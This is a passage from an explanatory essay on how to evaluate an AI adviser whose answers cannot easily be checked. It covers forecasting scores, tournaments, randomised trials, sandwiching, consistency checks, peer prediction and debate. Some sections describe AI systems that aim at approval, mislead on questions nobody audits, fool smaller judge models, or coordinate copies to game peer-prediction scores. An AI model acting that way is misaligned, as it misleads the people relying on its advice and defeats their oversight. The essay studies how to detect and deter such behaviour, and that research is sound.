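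Sealing forecasts until after the event keeps them from influencing the outcome, but it also keeps anyone from acting on them. As a compromise, evaluators could publish a random half of the forecasts and seal the rest. If the published ones came true more often, the difference would show how much the adviser was influencing events, and evaluators could judge its knowledge by the sealed half. They can also ask for forecasts of things that no announcement can affect, such as the height of a storm surge.

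### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is necessary for trusting a forecaster's probabilities, but it isn't enough to make them useful. Suppose two forecasters each give the chance of a flood at the start of ten winters, and floods come in three of them. The first says 30% every time. The second says 60% for five winters, three of which bring floods, and 0% for the remaining five, which are all dry. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps people decide which winters to prepare for.

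The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. For each forecast, the evaluator subtracts the outcome (for example, 1 if a flood happens and 0 if it doesn't) from the stated probability and squares the result, then averages the squares. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

- First forecaster: (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21
- Second forecaster: (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²) / 10 = 0.12

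If the second forecaster had said 100% instead of 60% to sound more certain, its score would have been 0.20, and it would have lost nearly all of its advantage. In general, if an event has a true probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second term penalizes stating any probability other than the true one. Human raters often reward an assertive tone, but under the Brier score a system does best, on average, by stating its actual estimate.

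### How many questions it takes

A better score may only be luck, and it takes a surprising number of questions to find out. Suppose the system and the hydrologists answer the same questions, and the evaluator subtracts one side's squared error from the other's on each question. Let d be the true average difference and s its standard deviation, which measures how much the difference varies from question to question. The number of questions needed is

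n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / d)²

The 1.645 gives the test at most a 5% chance of declaring the system better when it is only equal to the experts, and the 0.842 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage of size d. If s is 0.15, the test needs about 155 questions to detect an average difference of 0.03, and about 1,390 to detect one of 0.01. An advantage one-third as large takes nine times as many questions to detect, so a system only a little wiser than the experts would be hard to identify even under ideal conditions.

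The questions must also be independent. Ten questions about the same storm provide little more evidence than one, because a single misjudgement about the storm could make all ten answers wrong.

### Clean records and rare disasters

Forecasting tests work best for events that happen often, unlike the large-scale errors that wisdom avoids on Cotton-Barratt's definition.

Suppose an adviser has guided n large decisions and none has ended in disaster. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of this clean record is (1 − f)ⁿ. An evaluator can reject any failure rate that would make the record less than 5% likely, which leaves rates up to about 3/n. After 100 clean decisions, the adviser could still have a failure rate of 3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster in the next 50 decisions would be 78%. Showing that the failure rate was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000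 clean decisions, or three centuries at ten decisions a year.

A clean record also does little to distinguish a very safe adviser from a fairly safe one. An adviser that causes a disaster once in 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of getting through 100 without one, while an adviser ten times as dangerous has a 37% chance. A record of 100 decisions without a disaster therefore multiplies the odds that an adviser is the safer kind by only about 2.5.

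These figures are valid only if future decisions resemble past ones, which they may not if the government starts with minor matters and moves on to major ones as its trust grows. Evaluators can learn faster by counting smaller errors and near misses, such as surges that fall outside the range the system gave. But a system could give accurate surge ranges and still recommend a plan that defeats its own purpose.

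### AI forecasters against the best people

By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence wasn't good enough to show that they were better.

In the FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus compares the pooled forecasts of the ten leading bots with those of its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores since 2024, where a negative score means the professionals did better.

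| Tournament | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The 95% confidence interval for the spring result ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been the better one. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. By the formula above, confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,300 questions, but the two teams had only 99 in common.

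The professionals still do better as individuals. In the summer tournament they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup that anyone can enter, and an AI won it for the first time on September 5, 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours on it. But the people who enter aren't necessarily the best human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares cup results to exhibition matches.

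Some developers have also made money with their bots. One turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. It is much harder to win that much from other bettors by eloquence alone than to impress a cabinet that way, but a tally of results would also have to include the developers whose bots lost money.

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a running test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the test's questions are generated from databases, on subjects such as share prices, and AI systems had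 drawn level on these in May. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and Cassi's system had now moved slightly ahead of the superforecasters on those.

### What the scores leave uncertain

The superforecasters' predictions in that comparison are old. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 39 of them forecast once, in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone and updated little, although superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. But the Forecasting Research Institute itself lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

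Copying is a more serious problem. Forecasters see the current market price with each market question, and that price already pools the judgement of many people. Dominus calculates that someone who only repeated the price would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Most of their apparent forecasting skill therefore came from the price, and they would have scored higher by repeating it unchanged.

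Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did clearly worse than the market price. The two with the strongest evidence of beating it were Cassi's system, which scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who scored 75.6. Neither result would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of forecasters tested. Dominus argues that these two can fairly be tested separately because other people had already singled them out. Even so, their average squared errors, measured relative to the market's, differ by only 0.0047. If s were 0.15, as in the earlier example, establishing which was better would require about 6,300 questions that both had answered.

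The choice of questions also matters. For half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders were already nearly certain of the answer. Good Judgment complains that some of the benchmark's other questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really database questions, unlike those decision-makers bring to it.

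A good average can also hide a subject on which the forecaster is usually wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. These errors may all come from one big mistake, or the usual method of starting from past frequencies may fail when a field changes this fast. Anyone seeking advice on AI policy would need to know which explanation is right, and couldn't learn that from the overall score.

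The questions are also mostly short-term. The cup covers four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted that the questions resolved so far leaned towards the shortest horizons. Longer tests take years. In 2022, 169 people made forecasts about long-term risks to humanity, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score them on only the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate. With s at 0.15, though, 38 questions would reliably reveal a difference only if it was at least 0.06, which is half the gap between the score for always saying 50% (0.25) and a fairly good forecaster's score (0.13).

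### Testing on the past

Evaluators who can't wait for predictions to resolve can ask about past events, but a language model may have read about them. Telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research and other work, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcomes.

Answers can also leak in through web searches, since a page with an old date may contain later edits. The review describes a system called AIA Forecaster that scored 0.108 on past questions, slightly better than the 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. Even a small leak could matter, because a system no better than the superforecasters would gain the same 0.003 lead if it knew the answers to just 3% of the questions.

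A cleaner method is to train a model only on text written before a certain date and ask it what happened next. For example, evaluators could train a model on text up to 1950 and ask which parts of the English and Dutch coasts would flood in the next thirty years. They could then check whether it gave high probabilities to the places hit by the North Sea flood of 1953. Such a test can cover decades of events in an afternoon, and the model cannot influence the outcomes. Astral Codex Ten describes stripping an AI of all knowledge of modern events as the dream way to study long-term forecasting.

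The evaluator would have to generate the questions by a rule, such as asking about every stretch of coast, because a question about one town in one year would reveal that something had happened there. The model might be weaker than a modern one because there is less old text to learn from. Thirty years of coastal floods may also depend on two or three storms, so there would be far fewer independent questions than there appear to be. An excellent result would show that models built in this way can forecast decades ahead, but the ministers' current adviser is a different model, and the evaluator would have to argue that it was similar enough to share the ability.

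### Trials of advice

People usually want an adviser to improve their decisions. Unlike a forecasting score, a randomised trial measures that directly. Researchers give the advice to a randomly chosen group and compare their outcomes with those of the other participants. Because the groups are chosen at random, a sufficiently large difference in outcomes is probably due to the advice. As with a forecast, nobody has to judge whether the advice was convincing.

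*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run at the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 people representative of the British public. Some of them discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% of this group later said they had followed its advice. The figure was 60% even when the problem was severe or the recommendation was high-stakes, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. The researchers asked about well-being again after two weeks and found no significant lasting benefit compared with casual conversation.

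That result is useful because the usual signs of good advice would have suggested otherwise. Most people trusted the advice enough to act on it, and talking to a chatbot can make people feel better at the time. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* found that people who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot were happier straight afterwards than people who wrote about the same topics in a journal. An evaluator who measured only immediate mood, or only how many people followed the advice, would have concluded that the adviser was good for them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. People liked the AI's advice better than a human's, but neither kind of advice changed how they behaved when money was at stake.

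The trial doesn't show that the advice was bad. Two weeks is a short time for a career change to show benefits, people reported their own compliance, and the advice could have helped some people and harmed others, for an average effect of zero. GPT-4o is also an old model. The same method could be used to test a newer one, and the results might differ.

Although a government can't run a randomised trial on a single estuary, it could run one on smaller decisions. Suppose 20% of coastal councils suffer a preventable failure in their flood defences over five years, and following the system's maintenance advice would cut this to 10%. With the same error rates as before, the trial would need about 155 councils in each group. Most countries probably don't have that many, so a trial of feasible size would be likely to detect a benefit only if the adviser were very good.

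Someone also has to choose what the trial measures. A system that flatters people could win if the measure is how satisfied they are with the advice. If the trial measures only flood damage, a system that persuaded everyone to leave the coast would score very well, even if leaving did them more harm than the floods would have.

### Early luck

In *Track Records*, Huang uses a simulation to show that even records everyone can see and assess may fail to reveal the real experts. Simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin, updates their estimate with varying amounts of error, and predicts the next toss. Everyone can see everyone else's record, and most shift their estimates towards those of the scientists with the best records.

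Over 600 runs, scientists who relied on each other's track records were less accurate on average than a comparison group in which each relied only on their own tosses. The most trusted scientists were much less likely to be the most accurate. A few scientists had good records early on by luck, everyone else moved towards their opinions, and the opinions then became so similar that it was hard to tell from further records who was better. Huang gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and two scientists whose estimates are 70% and 72%. It would take about 13,000 tosses, by the sample-size formula, to tell which scientist was better.

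Ignoring each other's records for the first 50 tosses helped the scientists a great deal, and their accuracy improved sharply once they began to use the records. Having half of the scientists choose at random whom to listen to helped only a little, because some ended up listening to bad forecasters.

This is a simple model, and Huang notes that another one, in which people learn slowly whom to consult, has a better result. But AI forecasting shares some features with the simple model. If governments all adopted whichever system won the first cup, and other developers tuned their systems to agree with it, the forecasts of a lucky early winner could become the standard view. Many systems already stay close to the market price. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with it. One developer told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems would soon dominate the prediction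 markets themselves, in which case the price that the systems consult would largely reflect their own forecasts.

### What forecasting skill leaves out

The ministers could ask the system for two forecasts, one for building the barrier and one for moving the towns, but they could never score the forecast for the plan they rejected. Skill at ordinary forecasts may not carry over to these conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the report. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

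Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Governments tend to build barriers where they expect bad storms, so floods may be more likely in places with barriers than in places without them, even though the barriers reduce flooding. To choose between plans, the ministers need to know what the barrier itself would change. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs. This lets them score causal forecasts, but only about events in the game.

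The effects the ministers care about will also take decades to appear. Sea level, building costs and where people want to live could all change in ways that a four-month question doesn't cover, and small errors about each could add up. Good short-term forecasts are some evidence that the system understands estuaries, but they can't show how quickly its accuracy declines as it predicts further ahead.

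A forecasting test also doesn't reveal what a system is trying to achieve. The evil sage from the first section could have an excellent Brier score. The ministers might try to turn the question of goals into a forecast by asking how likely the residents are to be glad of the move in ten years. They could check the answer with a survey, but it would measure the residents' approval, which a persuasive adviser would have had ten years to influence.

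## Judging answers that nobody can check

Suppose the AI adviser has passed every forecasting test the ministers gave it. They still have to decide whether to believe it about moving the towns, which no forecasting test can settle. If they do believe it, they are probably relying on an argument like this:

1. The system was right on the questions people could check.
2. The questions people can't check are similar to those in the ways that matter.
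3. The system has the same aim when it answers both.
4. So it is probably right on the questions people can't check.

People often judge human experts by checking whatever claims they can and using the results to estimate how accurate the rest are. One reader recommends this in a comment on *Evaluating expertise*, a forum post about deciding whom to believe. The reader gives the example of the medieval philosopher Ibn Tufail, whose metaphysics is hard to refute, but who also wrote that men can be born from mud.

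A better record adds little to this argument if the other premises are doubtful. Suppose the system was right on 95% of the checked questions, and the ministers think there is a 60% chance that the unchecked questions are similar and, independently, a 60% chance that the system's aim is the same. Suppose also that if either premise is false, the system does only as well as a coin toss on yes-or-no questions, though a deceptive system could do worse. The ministers should then expect it to be right on 66% of the unchecked questions (0.36 × 95% + 0.64 × 50%). A perfect record would raise this only to 68%, but becoming 90% sure of each of the other premises would raise it to 86%.

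Luck, copying and leaked answers can give an AI a good track record it doesn't deserve. Sealed forecasts and large samples rule out most of these cases, so the premises about similarity and aim are the doubtful ones.

### Are the unchecked questions similar?

If the ministers picked 30 of the system's claims at random and found all of them correct, they could conclude that it was probably wrong in less than 10% of all its claims. But they can only pick from the claims they can check, and whatever makes a claim easy to check may also make it easier to get right.

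The way models are trained gives a reason to expect this. When software can test an answer, as in mathematics and programming, grading takes milliseconds and costs a fraction of a cent, according to *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026). Developers can therefore train a model on millions of attempts. When grading needs people or large models, training on that scale is too expensive. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also links a clean training signal to having a way to verify answers.

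Developers improve a system's accuracy using the same easy checks that evaluators use to measure it. On questions without such checks, developers often train for approval, which can make a system more convincing without making it more correct. The ministers' adviser could be excellent at hydraulic calculations but merely persuasive about what to do with the towns.

Checking an answer may also be no easier than producing it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested language models as checkers and found that, for some tasks, verifying an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. It cites an earlier finding that models can improve themselves at Sudoku but not at recalling facts. A finished Sudoku grid can be checked against the rules, but the text of a history essay doesn't reveal whether a date in it is right.

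An AI that is accurate on questions people can check may be similarly accurate on questions they can't, and the best argument for this is that many skills carry over. The case for moving coastal towns, for example, depends partly on surge heights, costs and how families respond to being moved, and the system presumably reads and weighs evidence in much the same way whether or not anyone can check the result. Ministers can test this by grouping questions by how much work it takes to check them, from a minute with a reference book to a month of fieldwork. If the system is right about 95% of the time in every group, that supports the argument. If its accuracy falls from 95% to 75% as checking gets harder, they should expect it to do worse on questions that no amount of fieldwork can settle.

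### Does the system have the same aim?

A system that aims at the truth and one that aims at approval can give the same answers to every question people can check, like the two reporters in the vault example. Success on those questions therefore can't show the ministers which kind of system they have.

A system can treat checked and unchecked questions differently only if it can tell them apart. The ministers could therefore pick 30 of its claims at random, including ones that seem too expensive to check, and pay to have each one fully investigated. If the system was misleading them on 10% of the claims it expected nobody to investigate, they would have a 96% chance of catching at least one. The threat of audits could also remove the incentive to mislead. But audits only work for claims that someone could check with enough money, and no investigation could settle how much today's residents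 should sacrifice for people living in 2100.

### Testing the method of checking

Whatever method the ministers use to question the system, they can find out whether it works by trying it on questions whose answers someone else knows. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed experiments of this kind, now called *sandwiching*, in 2021. The name refers to choosing a model whose ability lies between that of laypeople and that of experts. An experiment has four steps:

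1. Experts answer a set of questions, and the experimenters hide their answers.
2. People without the expertise try to answer the same questions by using the model and some method of getting reliable information from it.
3. The experimenters compare their answers with the experts', and with what the people and the model achieve separately.
4. If the method failed, the researchers change it and try again.

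In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early version with two hard sets of questions. They simply let people talk to the model, which worked imperfectly but surprisingly well. According to *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers have since used the approach to assess other methods, such as training a large model on the imperfect answers of a smaller one.

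Later results show that a method can fail when the model has learned to mislead. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, which had much the same form as sandwiching, training for approval led hurried evaluators to accept more wrong answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) reports an experiment in which small language models judged the answers of larger ones. When the larger models were told to deceive and were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's scores distinguished honest answers less accurately than random guessing.

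If a method fails in a sandwiching experiment, the ministers have good reason not to use it on the estuary. If it succeeds, they know that it can bring laypeople up to the level of experts, but not whether it can take anyone further, because the experiment needs someone who already has the answers. The method might work only because the model repeats what experts believe. And, as in an examination, the model would lose marks wherever it was right and the experts were wrong.

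Researchers can look at how a method's success changes as the gap in ability widens. If its success steadily declines, the method is a poor choice for judging a system beyond all experts. A method that stays reliable is more promising, but trusting it at wider gaps than those tested means assuming that the trend continues.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises a practical problem too. If people train a system with a method they trust and the system then seems to misbehave, they have to decide whether it has gone wrong or they have failed to understand it. The ministers would face this choice whenever the system's advice struck them as terrible.

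### Answers that can't all be right

People can sometimes tell that two answers can't both be right, even when they can't check either one alone. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using such contradictions to find mistakes in systems that are better than people.

Suppose the adviser gives a 70% chance that the sea wall will fail by 2040. In a separate conversation, it gives a 50% chance that the wall won't fail by then. Exactly one of these things will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. If the adviser were willing to bet at its own odds, someone could take its money without knowing anything about walls:

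- The bettor sells the adviser a ticket that pays £1 if the wall fails, for 70p.
- The bettor also sells it a ticket that pays £1 if the wall doesn't fail, for 50p.
- The bettor has collected £1.20 and will have to pay out exactly £1, for a certain profit of 20p.

Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is *coherent*, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The bettor's profit proves that at least one of the adviser's answers is wrong, but it doesn't show which, so the wall's chance of failing could still be 70%, 50% or some other number.

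Fluri and colleagues found such errors even in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the game. When the team did this to 200,000 positions, the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of them, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In another position, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but lowered that chance to 0% after the move was made. A novice could see that something was wrong without knowing the best move.

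The same test works on judgements with no agreed answer. The team asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an old language model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with the criminal records changed. In 78 cases the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

Newer models still make such errors. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities about the next day's stock returns, putting each question in a separate session. They calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee for each pound of tickets traded. In the sea wall example, that profit was 10p, since the bettor made 20p on tickets with a face value of £2. The models' averages ranged from 0.2p to 20p.

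Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to their questions, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Most of the notes made the probabilities given by GPT-OSS-120B, one of the more coherent models, less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. But when the researchers asked it all 14 related questions at once, the incoherence nearly disappeared. Evaluators should therefore ask related questions separately, because a system that sees them together can make its answers agree.

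These checks need no outcomes, so the ministers could use them today on forecasts for 2060. Some also correlate with accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared models' results on ten kinds of check with their Brier scores, which measure accuracy. The best check, on conditional probabilities, had a correlation of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Other checks gave little or no information about accuracy. The researchers tested only a small selection of forecasters, and part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

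### Coherent and wrong

A system can pass every consistency check and still be wrong about what matters. If the adviser were certain that the sea would fall by a metre before 2060, it could give coherent probabilities for floods, house prices and repair bills, all based on that mistake. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question passes several of their checks.

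Making a system more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to fit together better, but found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on other checks. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of reconciling GPT-5.1's forecasts in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. Asking a language model without special training to reconcile them removed every inconsistency they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their own method, which trained a model to read the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts before changing them, removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only about 3%, presumably because the numbers alone don't show which forecast to change.

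So an inconsistency is strong evidence of a mistake, but passing these checks is only weak evidence of wisdom. That evidence will weaken further if developers train systems to pass the checks, since a merely persuasive system could learn to do so too. The ministers should keep some of their checks secret and look for contradictions where the developers are unlikely to have thought of looking.

### Paying for honesty without an answer key

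It is sometimes possible to reward honest answers without knowing which answers are correct. *Peer prediction* does this by scoring people on how much their answers help to predict someone else's. Qiu and colleagues apply it to language models. A referee, which can be a much weaker model, estimates how likely one model is to give a certain answer, then sees another model's answer and estimates again. The score is

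ln(probability of the peer's answer after seeing yours / probability before seeing yours)

Suppose two inspectors examine the sea wall separately. It is equally likely to be weak or sound, and each inspector reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. An inspector who finds it weak knows there is a 68% chance that the other one does too (0.8² + 0.2²). If the referee expects honest reports, the inspectors' average scores look like this:

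| What the inspectors do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both report what they found | 0.07 |
| One reports the opposite, the other is honest | −0.21 for the liar |
| Both report the opposite of what they found | 0.07 |
| Both follow a secret rule that makes them always agree | 0.31 |

Neither inspector can score higher by lying if the other is honest, so honesty is an *equilibrium*. An uninformative report would score 0, so the scoring also rewards saying something useful. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no other equilibrium gives a higher score than honesty. They assume that each participant has private information and that all participants start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. A larger and more varied group can make up for differences in those beliefs. Their proofs don't cover participants who coordinate.

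Copies of one model might coordinate without any plan. If they have all learned to say what ministers like to hear, each copy's answer helps predict the others', and this shared habit works like the secret rule in the table. A referee who knew the rule could remove the reward for following it, because the score counts only what the referee couldn't already predict. But the method is used because the referee has less knowledge than the models, and so the referee may not know the rule.

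In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of a model and told some of them to deceive. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive copies scored better when there were two or three of them. With a much smaller referee, however, the honest copies did better when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed with three.

The method did well in other tests. After the team trained a model to deceive, retraining it with peer prediction scores from a referee about 60 times smaller restored most of its lost accuracy. Unlike direct judging by a small model, peer prediction worked better as the gap in size grew, including gaps of more than 100 times. But the results depended heavily on the subject. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The ministers' question about the towns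 seems closer to the humanities than to mathematics.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies a similar idea to forecasts. In a self-resolving market, people forecast one after another and see all the earlier forecasts. The market may close at random after each one. Most participants earn money according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one, while the last few get a fixed fee. Honest forecasting can be profitable because the final forecaster has seen the most information, which makes the final forecast a reasonable stand-in for the truth.

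This also assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and that each person's information is independent of the others', given the true answer. If ten copies of one model took part, the last copy would probably share the others' mistakes, so moving towards a shared mistake would be rewarded as much as moving towards the truth.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also questions the simpler approach of running an ordinary market and paying out on its final price, since that price would be a bubble with no fundamental value. Researchers once paid out this way on predictions about whether scientific results would replicate, because the replications were taking too long. The market was right 75% of the time, but this is weak evidence about such markets in general, because the traders had thought the replications would decide who won.

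### The teaching test

If the system understands estuaries better than the hydrologists do, it may be able to teach them something. The ministers could test this by randomly assigning young engineers to learn from either the system or the best human teachers. After a few months, both groups would work without AI on new problems that someone else chose, such as working out which of a hundred old sea walls had failed. If the system's students did better, they must have learned something true and useful, or learned to think better.

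The system couldn't pass by persuasion alone. It might convince its students that they understood silt, but if its theory of silt was wrong, believing it wouldn't help them pick out the walls that failed. The examiners would have to rely on the students' results and ignore how much they felt they had learned. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) describes students in university mathematics who sincerely say they follow material they can't use. Some, for example, can state the formal definition of a limit but can't apply it.

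A successful test would also make people better judges of the system. *Ascertaining Learning* argues that overseeing an AI is easy where its answers are easy to check, but requires full competence on unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments, the tasks where AI is most useful. Letting the system do all the work could erode that competence. The paper cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people responsible for monitoring a process while they lose the skills they need to monitor it. The ministers should therefore also test engineers who have used the system for a year without being taught.

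A patient tutor could pass the test merely by explaining the standard textbooks well, so some of the problems should be ones where the system's theory and the textbooks disagree. A system with excellent judgement could fail because, like AlphaGo's policy network, it couldn't explain its judgements, or because what it knew was too complicated for anyone to learn. A system that aimed at approval could teach honestly about old walls, where its students would face an examination, and mislead them about the towns.

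### Results and methods

*Evaluating expertise* describes two ways to judge experts: as a "black box", by past accuracy alone, or as a "clear box", by what makes them accurate. For the clear box approach, it suggests looking at how much data and feedback the experts have had, whether they have reasons to find and tell the truth, how intelligent and attentive they are, how well they think, and how long they have spent on the topic.

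A leading AI system would have plenty of data, computing power and time spent whether it was wise or merely persuasive, so feedback and incentives are a better way to tell the difference. The ministers could ask the developer whether the system learned about flood defences from how they performed or from people's ratings of its answers, and have an auditor check the training records. One reader of the post, who coaches teachers, doubts that many fields offer fast and accurate feedback. Even in golf, the reader says, it is nearly impossible to know which instructors improve their students the most.

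Results are harder to fake than methods, but methods can show how far to trust the results. Suppose the system has forecast storm surges well for ten years. Its record might be the same whether it modelled how wind and pressure move water or matched each storm to similar ones in the past. If the sea rises by half a metre, forecasts from modelling may still be good, but forecasts from matching may not be, because there are no past storms at that sea level.

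The ministers shouldn't simply believe the system's account of its method, since models can misdescribe how they reach their answers, but they can test that account. If the system claims to use pressure readings, they could give it altered readings in a trial and see whether its forecasts change as the method implies. They could also work out where such a method should fail and check whether the system fails there. If the system fails where expected, they can better judge which unchecked questions are similar to the checked ones.

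### Questions of value

None of this shows the ministers how to weigh the interests of people who want to stay in their home town against those of people who will live there in a hundred years. The philosopher Sarah McGrath compares moral experts with weather forecasters. People can check a forecaster against the weather, but they have no comparable way to check someone's moral judgements without relying on their own. Michael Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. Someone who needs moral advice usually can't tell whether it is good, because the knowledge needed to judge the advice would make it unnecessary.

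C. Thi Nguyen calls a subject a *cognitive island* if it takes expertise to recognise an expert in it and it has no connection to another subject where outsiders can test people. He rejects the conclusion that non-experts there are helpless, but thinks that those with poor judgement risk choosing advisers whose judgement is also poor. The advisers then make the non-experts' judgement worse, which leads them to choose even worse advisers.

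The best reply is that people can still check parts of a moral answer. Many moral judgements depend on facts, and an adviser who thinks families soon get over losing their homes may be wrong about that. People can also check whether the system is consistent. If it recommends moving a poor town but protecting a rich one, and changes its advice when ministers swap only the towns' incomes, it should be able to give a reason that it also accepts in other cases. People also agree about many clear cases, and a system that gets those wrong has a serious fault.

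These checks can rule out careless or obviously cruel advisers, but they help much less in choosing between two coherent, well-informed systems that agree on every clear case and disagree about the towns. Going from clear moral cases to hard ones again assumes that the two are similar, and here there is no fieldwork to test that assumption. The ministers can still ask each system for its reasons and decide which they accept, but a more persuasive system would have an advantage. If the ministers already care little about people in 2100, they will probably prefer the system that agrees with them, and a few years of its advice may leave them caring even less.

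## The argument that debate favours the truth

If a system might win the ministers over just by being more persuasive, they could make it argue against another system that is equally persuasive. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems in this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). A debate goes like this:

1. Two equally capable systems, such as two copies of one model, receive a question.
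2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one, so neither has to lie.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge, who knows less than either system, reads the debate and picks a winner.
5. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and training makes both systems more likely to argue in ways that win.

The judge might be told to choose whichever system "said the most useful true thing". The hope is that trained systems will give good answers even without a debate, because they have learned to avoid answers they couldn't defend. The ministers could also hold a debate about the estuary itself.

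### One house out of 8,192

Suppose the three towns have 8,192 houses, and the ministers want to know how many a two-metre surge would flood. A surveyor can check a house by measuring the height of its doorstep, but there isn't time to visit them all. One system, the claimant, answers 3,100, which makes moving the towns look more urgent. The other, the challenger, answers 2,400, which is the true number.

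The claimant now has to divide the houses into two equal groups and say how many in each would flood. It says 1,900 in the north and 1,200 in the south. The challenger knows the true number is 1,200 in each, so it disputes the northern figure. The claimant then divides the northern houses in two, and the challenger again disputes a figure that is too high. The claimant can choose where to put its extra houses, but it can't make both figures correct, because they have to add up to the total it has just defended. After 13 divisions, one house is left. The claimant says it would flood, the surveyor finds that its doorstep is well above the water, and the claimant loses.

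The judge has done 13 sums and had one house measured. If the claimant had said 2,400 and given true figures throughout, it would have been right about whichever house the challenger chose. Honesty is therefore the claimant's best strategy.

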